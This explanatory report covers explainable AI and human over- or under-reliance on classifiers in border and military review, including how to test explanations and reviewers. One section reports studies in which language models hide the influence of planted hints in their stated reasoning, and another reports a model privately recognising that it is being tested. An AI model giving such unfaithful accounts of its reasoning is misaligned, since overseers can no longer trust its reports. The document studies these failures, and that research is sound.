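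LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Agreement doesn't prove much either. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that in nearly every test case, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models of wine quality, and that neither LIME nor SHAP fully captured the direction in which predictions moved when features changed. An agency should choose its method before it sees any results, based on what reviewers need to know. If staff can choose afterwards, they will be tempted to keep whichever explanation makes the flag look most justified. People can also deliberately build models or prepare data so that standard explanations look harmless while the decisions remain biased.

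### Scrambling the model

A heat map that looks sensible may depend little on what the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. At each step they made a new heat map and measured how similar it was to the original. Replacing the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

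When the researchers scrambled the network, Grad-CAM and simple gradient maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces a score back through the network and discards negative signals, stayed the same however much of the network they scrambled. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects and learns nothing from data. Maps from some other methods changed numerically, but a person could still see the outline of the bird in the picture. An officer looking at such a map could not have told that the network was useless.

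*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that this result depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the check. The original photographs usually had one main object, so the maps from a trained and an untrained network might both reasonably outline it.

Researchers still use this check. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, reports correlations between a network's original maps and the maps it produces after its weights are scrambled. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 when only the final layer was scrambled and to below 0.2 when the scrambling went deeper. The correlation for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, stayed at about 0.8 until the scrambling went past the network's last two stages. *Scaling Vision Models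 Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that most maps changed when the weights did. But most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when the researchers shuffled an image's pixels, which destroys any object in it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several techniques more elaborate than heat maps, including some causal analyses, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing every explanation against a specific alternative, such as the explanation the same method gives for an untrained network.

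An explanation that passes this check depends on the model, but it may still describe the model incorrectly. A failure is more informative, especially if the test images resemble those in actual use. A baggage-scanner vendor should be able to run the check in a day, with an inspector watching if the weights are secret.

### Reasons that language models give

Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a language model's stated reason mentions what drove its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and keep the cases in which the answer changes to match the hint. They then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. A 2025 study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

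*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models often follow hints that appeal to the user's opinion, but they mentioned these hints only 53.9% of the time. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an analyst who sees only the final answer could miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

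An agency can run this test on its own material. It could take 200 old tips, add a false note to each saying that a previous officer had marked it "routine", and count how many labels change. If 40 labels change and the written reasons mention the note in only 10 of those cases, the reasons omit the note's influence in three quarters of the cases where it changed the label.

A planted hint shows whether a model hides one particular influence, but reasons that omit something may still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much they help an observer predict the model's behaviour. They gave 18 models short profiles to classify, for example by whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar profile, with and without its stated reasons. The score is the share of possible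 improvement that the reasons delivered:

(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, the score is 0.06 / 0.25 = 24%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, and their own explanations were more useful than those written for them by other models, even stronger ones. But 5–15% of explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men despite that principle.

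Results are mixed on whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are much better at proposing text edits that actually reverse their own predictions, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among commercial models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) found that asking for an explanation can itself change the model's answer, so the agency should test the model with the same instructions that analysts will use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

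Written reasons may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this concern at the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The company's interpretability team now focuses on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Translating that activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

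*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the pattern from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. An agency that uses a commercial model through a contractor usually can't see the model's internal activity, so analysts there still need quotations they can check.

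### Why some explanations help reviewers and others mislead them

Researchers seldom check whether explanations help people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a human study. The true share is probably higher, since their search relied on titles and abstracts and would have missed human studies mentioned only in the main text. They cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five involved users. Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

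Better experiments measure what people do when the AI is wrong. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had 1,626 people judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI roughly as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People were more accurate with the AI's help, but explanations didn't improve their accuracy further.

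Readable models can have a similar effect. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model, and showed only some of them the model's weights. Seeing the weights helped people predict the model's output when it had only two features. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a serious objection to assuming that a readable model makes review effective, though there are other reasons to choose one.

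People may believe an explanation that sounds authoritative even when it is wrong. In a 2023 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims. Accuracy was 59% without help, 74% with an explanation written by ChatGPT and 73% with passages from Wikipedia. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 54% for people who read the passages on the same claims.

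Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions in which explanations reduced over-reliance. In five experiments with 731 people, published in 2023, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to. Some participants also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. A wrong route ran through a wall, so these participants could spot the error much faster than by solving the maze. People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers on hard mazes, but it made little difference on easy ones, which they could solve themselves. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake.

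The difference seems to lie mainly in how cheaply an explanation lets someone verify the output. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld made this argument in a 2023 review. A reviewer has reason to check an output if

cost of checking < probability that it is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong output.

Suppose an analyst thinks 5% of labels are wrong and would do ten minutes' work to avoid one mistake. It is then worth spending up to 30 seconds checking each label. An explanation that cuts the check from two minutes to ten seconds makes checking worthwhile. If a fluent paragraph instead persuades the analyst that only 1% of labels are wrong, and the check still takes two minutes, it is worth spending only six seconds on each label. The route through the maze made checking easier. Highlighted words in a law-school question made the AI look more competent, but people still had to work through the whole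 argument.

The maze experiments are the best evidence for this account because they varied the difficulty of the explanation within the same task. Comparisons between the other studies are weaker evidence because the tasks and participants differed in many ways. None of the participants was a border officer or intelligence analyst at work, and mazes are unusual in that a wrong answer is easy to recognise once somebody points it out.

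A useful explanation points to something that would look different if the flag were wrong, and the officer must be able to check it. For the passport flag, "this number series began in 2021 but the printed date is 2018" is a good explanation because an officer with a reference table can check it in seconds, whereas "Country of issue, contribution 0.3" gives the officer nothing to check. A fact can be easy to verify and still be weak evidence of guilt. The traveller with the one-way ticket did pay cash, and confirming it may make the officer more confident without making the flag any more likely to be right.

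### An acceptance test

Before showing reviewers an explanation, the agency should test whether it improves their decisions. The test needs cases with known answers, including many that the classifier got wrong. These should be real mistakes from held-out data, because a made-up error may come with an obviously absurd explanation. Some should be cases that the classifier wrongly cleared.

The agency divides the cases into two similar sets, A and B. Half the reviewers judge set A with explanations and set B without, and the other half do the reverse. Each reviewer works under both conditions without seeing any case twice, and differences between reviewers or between sets largely cancel out. Half of each group should start with explanations and half without, so that improvement with practice or fatigue doesn't favor one condition. The reviewers should be the officers who will use the system,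 working under normal time pressure with the records they would have on duty.

The results have to separate the cases the classifier got right from the ones it got wrong. Suppose the shares of correct decisions are as follows:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 80% | 90% |
| Classifier wrong | 60% | 45% |

Whether this explanation helps depends on how often the classifier is right. If it is right 95% of the time, the explanation raises reviewers' overall accuracy from 79% to about 88%. If it is right 41% of the time, the explanation lowers their accuracy from 68% to 63%. The German passenger matches of 2025 were right 41% of the time, if we count every match that passed review as correct. The explanation makes no difference to overall accuracy when the classifier is right 60% of the time. An agency that tested the explanation mostly on easy, correct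 outputs would have approved it for both systems. Accuracy also counts every error equally, so an agency that considers a wrongful search worse than a missed smuggler, or the reverse, should weight the errors accordingly.

The test needs many cases to measure the drop precisely. With 100 decisions on wrong outputs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point drop runs from about 1 to 29 points. With 400 decisions per condition, it runs from about 8 to 22 points. Decisions by the same officer or on the same case tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

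A third condition, in which the explanation comes from a different but similar case, is worth adding if there are enough reviewers. If officers do just as well with the borrowed explanation, the content of the real one isn't helping them, and they may be looking harder just because an explanation is on the screen. The agency should also record how long each decision takes, since giving reviewers the same extra time without an explanation might work as well. Asking officers whether they like the explanation can help improve the display but can't replace these measurements.

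The agency should set the pass mark in advance. As a sensible minimum, the explanation should pass the faithfulness tests, and reviewers should catch at least as many of the classifier's mistakes with it as without it, allowing for the margin of error. An explanation that is faithful but doesn't help reviewers can stay available to developers and inspectors. An explanation can also help reviewers while misdescribing the model, perhaps because it happens to list good things to check. The agency can keep that list as a checklist but must not record it as the reason for the flag, because a traveller who challenges the decision would then be arguing against a reason the classifier never used. Retraining the classifier can change both results, so the agency has to repeat the tests before the new version goes live.

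## Measuring whether reviewers trust the classifier too much or too little

With or without an explanation, a reviewer can accept a wrong output (automation bias) or reject a correct one (algorithm aversion). An agency that measures only one of these errors may reduce it by making the other worse. For example, it might warn officers about false matches so often that they start to ignore true ones.

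Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles helped cause two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that the crews' established practice also favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

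Automation bias can cause errors of commission, such as holding an honest traveller because the classifier flagged them, and errors of omission, such as accepting a forged passport because the classifier raised no alert.

### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

Kahn and colleagues sort a reviewer's decisions into four outcomes:

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
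|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

An agency can fill in this table only if it knows the correct answers. It can calculate the override rate without them, but that rate doesn't show how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose two teams each review 100 flags, of which 90 are correct, and each team rejects 10. The first team rejects the 10 incorrect flags and makes no mistakes. The second rejects 10 correct flags and accepts all the incorrect ones, so it makes 20 mistakes with the same override rate.

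Agreement with a wrong output also doesn't prove that the output influenced the reviewer, who might have made the same mistake alone. Experimenters therefore often ask reviewers for an answer, show them the classifier's output and then ask again. Reviewers whose first answer already matched the output had nothing to follow or reject, and counting them can make an analysis badly misleading.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

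Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, an aircraft identification task. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a plane belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and some features were partly or fully hidden. After each answer they usually received advice, which the experimenters attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

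The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on quiz questions, how familiar they were with AI and how much they had used it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners are somewhat averse to AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about the right amount.

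A switching rate can't establish that last point, because switching to correct advice is a good decision. Someone who rarely switches may be a good judge of advice or merely stubborn. Some better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. But very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

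Most participants were also poor at the task. On average, they got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Taking advice is reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing. Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in trials where AI gave advice on the easier images, which participants could check against a guide. The survey group followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%), and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

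These percentages are low partly because the totals include trials with correct advice, where nobody could follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 870 trials with wrong advice and full participant data, and estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. About half the advice was wrong, so halving the original totals gives nearly the same rates: 143 / 796 ≈ 18% and 20 / 258 ≈ 8%.

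Even the higher figures include people whose first answer was wrong, so they had no right answer to abandon. In practice rounds, the public sample was right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If each group was as accurate in the main task, wrong advice made about 35% of the public and 10% of the cadets abandon a right answer. These are rough estimates, but the gap between the groups is probably wider than the original percentages indicate.

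The figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of 1,592 trials and the cadets in 44.4% of 516, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But those totals are close to the number of easy rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. If about half of that advice was right, participants would have rejected about 90% of the correct advice, which is hard to believe. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. So the experiment doesn't show how often either group distrusted correct advice.

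It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think their training may have helped but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and the result may partly reflect that skill. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

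Cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, although in this experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. Neither survey measured errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

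### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found aversion in a military setting. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used to recommend targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the basic design, in which participants receive intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts and assess it.

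Shereshevsky, a co-author of the study, describes its results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might be harmed, but more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

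This is useful evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will automatically defer to AI. But as Shereshevsky describes it, the experiment compares approvals for AI with approvals for human analysts, so it can show that people treat the two sources differently but not whether they treat either one correctly. If officers approve too many strikes on human advice, approving fewer on AI advice may be an improvement.

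The effect of the explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that explanations reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. But a higher approval rate isn't evidence of more thought. Suppose half of all recommendations are sound and explanations raise overall approval from 50% to 60%. Reviewers' judgement would have improved if approval of sound recommendations rose from 70% to 90% while approval of mistaken ones stayed at 30%. If approval of both rose by ten points, reviewers would only have become more accepting. The second pattern appeared in Gagan Bansal's experiments with reviews and law-school questions. To tell the two apart in targeting, researchers would need to include recommendations they know to be wrong and report approval of those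 separately.

### Wrong advice in simulated strikes and document review

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say from memory which kind it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

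When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1% before the robot's advice to 53.8% after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. This happened even though the robot had told participants it could make mistakes and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1% when the robot was a plain machine that displayed its advice as text.

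Their behaviour was less foolish than it sounds. Nobody learned whether an answer was right, so participants couldn't discover that the advice was random, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that the participant is right when they disagree are

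(0.65 × 0.2) to (0.35 × 0.8), or 0.13 to 0.28.

This is a 32% chance, so switching is sensible. The mistake is to believe the 80% figure without evidence. Reviewers are in much the same position if their agency never tells them how often its classifier is wrong.

The robot's agreement also raised participants' confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the robot agreed at random. A reviewer may therefore treat a classifier's output as independent confirmation even when the output carries no information.

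Professionals can be misled on familiar material too. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* tested US reviewers who decide how secret a document is by comparing it with an official guide. The reviewers, who are technical experts in the subjects they review, judged short extracts with and without a model's suggestions. Correct suggestions made them more accurate, and wrong ones caused more errors. Reviewers who made the same mistake as the model were also more confident than those who correctly ignored it. A supervisor who double-checks only the decisions reviewers feel unsure about would therefore miss many of these errors.

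### Face matching

Face-matching experiments show all four outcomes most clearly. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 Americans to judge whether 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, then answered again without seeing the photographs again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its six mistakes were all on pairs that had been difficult for a real system.

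Participants were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% with the system's help. They would have done much better by accepting every verdict. Hua and colleagues' published figures make it possible to work out roughly what happened when the system contradicted someone's first answer:

| System's verdict | Times it contradicted a participant | Participant switched | Participant kept the first answer |
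|---|---|---|---|
| Right | about 3,060 | 1,513 (49%) | about 1,550 |
| Wrong | about 340 | 138 (40%) | about 200 |

Participants were only slightly more likely to switch answers when the system was right, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice about 11 times as often as they gave up a right one. Trusting the system too little therefore reduced accuracy far more than trusting it too much, but only because the system was usually right. If most of the alerts that reach a reviewer are wrong, as in EU passenger screening, accepting all of them would be a much worse policy.

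Other face-matching studies had similar results. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that people who trusted automation more gained more from an accurate system. With the system's help, the average participant still did worse than the system alone, but a skilled subgroup did better. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, only 10% of pairs showed two different people. Yes-or-no answers from the system made participants more inclined to say that a pair matched, and they still made mistakes even when the system was always right.

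Another person's decision can influence reviewers too. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were after seeing an earlier decision about the pair. The decision shifted their ratings by the same amount whether the researchers attributed it to a computer or a person. An agency that replaced its face matcher with a junior officer's opinion might therefore have the same problem.

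### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *Black Box Warfare* compared AI advisers with human ones, while Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people gave in to a robot, with no human adviser for comparison. The two results are compatible, because people could prefer human advice and still accept too much advice from both humans and AI.

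How much a classifier sways people also depends partly on how difficult the judgement is. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who had guessed their first answer changed it to match a wrong verdict 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt definite. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision swayed people more when masks made faces harder to compare. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also switched more often on the harder images. This evidence is fairly strong because each study compared easy and hard judgements within the same task. It implies that a classifier influences reviewers most when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

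The experiments also differ in whether people could check the advice. Hua and colleagues removed the photographs before showing the verdict, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to rely on a fleeting memory. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues kept the evidence in view. They showed 81 officer cadets videos of an unknown person approaching friendly troops, and the cadets, who controlled a simulated gun, had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos carried labels that imitated an AI system's, such as the type of object the person was holding, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference.

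Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw, and that a warning about possible errors made them ignore the labels. But in the clearer videos of one scene, the statistical model implies that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle and only about 29% when it was a camera. A correct label could have helped with the camera. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the same videos, the data are compatible with correct labels raising the odds of a right decision by half or lowering them by a third, compared with the average.

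The contrast between these studies is weak evidence about checking because they differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the results of the maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues.

High stakes make people more cautious, but don't always make them more wary of the machine. In *Black Box Warfare*, aversion to the machine was strongest when a strike might harm many civilians. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, yet still followed random advice most of the time. Trust may also depend on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often accepted that a robot adviser had useful information but distrusted its moral reasoning. An officer may well accept a machine's face match but reject its recommendation on whether to detain someone.

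All these studies also differ from daily work. The West Point survey took a typical cadet 12 minutes, and wrong answers harmed nobody. Half of its advice was wrong, while a working classifier may be right hundreds of times in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Short experiments full of wrong advice may therefore underestimate automation bias. But an officer who might lose a job over a wrongful arrest has more reason to check than an online volunteer. Nobody can use these studies to predict how often an agent with Mobile Fortify, or an officer approving targets from Lavender, will accept a mistake.

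### Measuring an agency's own reviewers

An agency can get a more relevant answer by adding test cases with known answers, called seeded cases, to its reviewers' normal workload. Suppose back-office officers compare each traveller's photograph with the one in the passport, and a face matcher shows them a verdict of "same" or "different". The seeded cases are old pairs of photographs whose true answer the agency has since established. They should include real mistakes by the matcher or, if there are too few, pairs close to its threshold with the verdict reversed, as in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

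For a random half of the seeded decisions, the screen displays a message that the matcher is unavailable. These decisions show how officers decide without the matcher. Each seeded pair should go to some officers with the matcher's verdict and to others without it. The message also has to appear on some ordinary cases, or officers will learn that it marks a test.

The agency could instead ask officers for a first answer before showing them the matcher's verdict. This gives more information about each decision, but it changes the work, because officers must study the photographs before they know the verdict. It is therefore a poor way to measure a review in which the verdict normally comes first.

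If 40 officers each receive 20 seeded pairs in a month, the agency gets 800 decisions. Suppose they divide evenly among the eight conditions below, so that each percentage comes from 100 decisions:

| Photographs show | Matcher's verdict | Officers right without the verdict | Officers right with the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | "Same" (right) | 80% | 92% |
| The same person | "Different" (wrong) | 80% | 66% |
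| Two people | "Different" (right) | 70% | 88% |
| Two people | "Same" (wrong) | 70% | 52% |

When the matcher wrongly returned "different", officers made the wrong decision 34% of the time, compared with 20% without the matcher. The false alarms therefore caused 14 percentage points of commission errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 26 points. When the matcher wrongly returned "same", officers missed 48% of impostors, compared with 30% without it. The missing alarms therefore caused 18 points of omission errors, with an interval from about 5 to 31. As in the acceptance test for explanations, the real intervals are somewhat wider.

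Officers also let through 12% of the impostors whom the matcher had correctly identified. To decide whether they trust its alarms too much or too little, the agency has to combine these rates with the precision of the alarms in real use. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 alarms concern an impostor, and the seeded pairs are about as difficult as real ones:

| How the agency decides on 1,000 alarms | Impostors caught | Genuine travellers held |
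|---|---|---|
| It follows every alarm | 100 | 900 |
| Officers decide after seeing the alarm | 88 | 306 |
| Officers decide without seeing a verdict | 70 | 180 |

When officers see the alarm, they catch 18 more impostors than when it is hidden, but they also hold 126 more genuine travellers, or seven for each extra impostor. If they followed every alarm, they would catch another 12 impostors and hold another 594 genuine travellers, or about 50 for each extra impostor. If the agency is willing to hold up to 20 genuine travellers to catch one more impostor, its officers' present level of trust is better than hiding the alarm or following it every time. If the limit is only five, they trust the alarms too much, and if it is 60, they trust them too little. Senior officials should set this limit before they see the results.

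A month of seeded cases is too little to judge any one officer. Each officer sees about five wrong verdicts, and someone who accepts two of them could have a true error rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Managers should use the results to judge the arrangement as a whole. If they punish individuals based on so few cases, officers will start looking for test cases instead of impostors.

The results may also be too favourable. If one in 10,000 travellers is an impostor and an officer reviews 4,000 pairs a month, the officer will see a real impostor about once every two and a half months. Adding ten seeded impostors a month makes the job less monotonous and may keep officers more alert than usual. Using fewer seeded cases over a longer period reduces this problem but delays the results. The agency should also compare seeded and ordinary cases for giveaways such as old image formats or unusually fast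 loading.

Seeded cases of this kind work only when the correct answer is known, and an agency seldom knows it for predictions about terrorism. The agency can still measure how much a risk score influences reviewers by giving two groups copies of the same old files, with high scores for one group and low scores for the other. If reviewers refer 70% of the files with high scores and 30% of the same files with low scores, the score has changed about 40% of the decisions. That is far too much influence for a score that has never passed a test against outcomes.

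## Designing a review in which people can disagree with the machine

An agency that has measured its reviewers' performance and dislikes the results can give them more time for each case, change what appears on the screen and in what order, require a second opinion, or change the consequences they face for mistakes. Researchers have tested some of these changes thoroughly and others hardly at all.

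### How many people a review needs

In the million-traveller example, the classifier produces 1,009 flags, of which nine are correct. Reviewing them takes 168 hours at ten minutes each, or under six hours at twenty seconds each. If all the travellers pass through in one day, the ten-minute review needs seven reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes 28 people if each reviews cases for six hours. Flags also arrive in bunches, and if the busiest hour brings twice the average number, the agency needs 14 reviewers on duty then, or travellers will wait.

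Suppose the ten-minute review clears 95% of the wrong flags and keeps 90% of the right ones. About 50 wrong flags and 8 right ones remain, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 14%. A review multiplies the odds that a flag is right by

(share of right flags kept) / (share of wrong flags let through) = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

If reviewers cleared half the flags at random, precision would stay at 0.9%, and they would wrongly clear four or five of the nine people being sought.

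A fast review can take more staff time overall than a slow one. Suppose that reviewers who spend twenty seconds on each flag clear only 70% of the wrong flags and keep 80% of the right ones. They pass on 307 travellers, compared with 58 in the slow review. If each of those travellers takes up an hour of an officer's time at the airport, review and airport work together take 313 hours with the fast review and 226 with the slow one. The slow review also finds about one more sought person.

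It is usually better to split the work, with a quick first check limited to facts that can rule a match out, such as a different date of birth. If this check clears 60% of the wrong flags, the other 409 take 68 hours at ten minutes each, and the whole review takes 74 hours. But the remaining cases will be harder than average. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) describes this pattern in baggage screening, where automation leaves fewer operators with more responsibility for harder final decisions. The agency should therefore time its reviewers on hard cases before deciding how many to hire.

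Trials can give reviewers more time than they would have at work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes for each court file because they were inexperienced, but court staff typically spend about four. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says human overseers often have many cases and little time (Hindi, *Green*, 2025).

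### Why people miss rare targets

Even with enough time, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched simulated baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. Reviewers in the million-traveller example face the same problem, since fewer than 1% of the flags they check are right. Germany's passenger-data staff mostly do not face it, because they forwarded 41% of matches in 2025.

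The main cause is a change in how much evidence people demand. Suppose a screener's impression of how suspicious a bag looks follows a bell curve, and bags with weapons average 2.56 standard deviations above harmless ones. If the screener stops every bag more than 1.28 standard deviations above the harmless average, they miss 10% of weapons and stop 10% of harmless bags. If they raise the limit to 2.04, they miss 30% of weapons and stop 2% of harmless bags, although they can tell weapons from harmless objects as well as before.

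The stricter limit makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. If 20 of 1,000 bags contain weapons, it cuts total mistakes from 100 to 26 but raises the number of missed weapons from two to six.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "nothing there". Their threshold for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. Any advantage professionals had over novices was not statistically significant. The true average shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*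 reports that people also search less thoroughly when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects and deciding sooner that there is no target.

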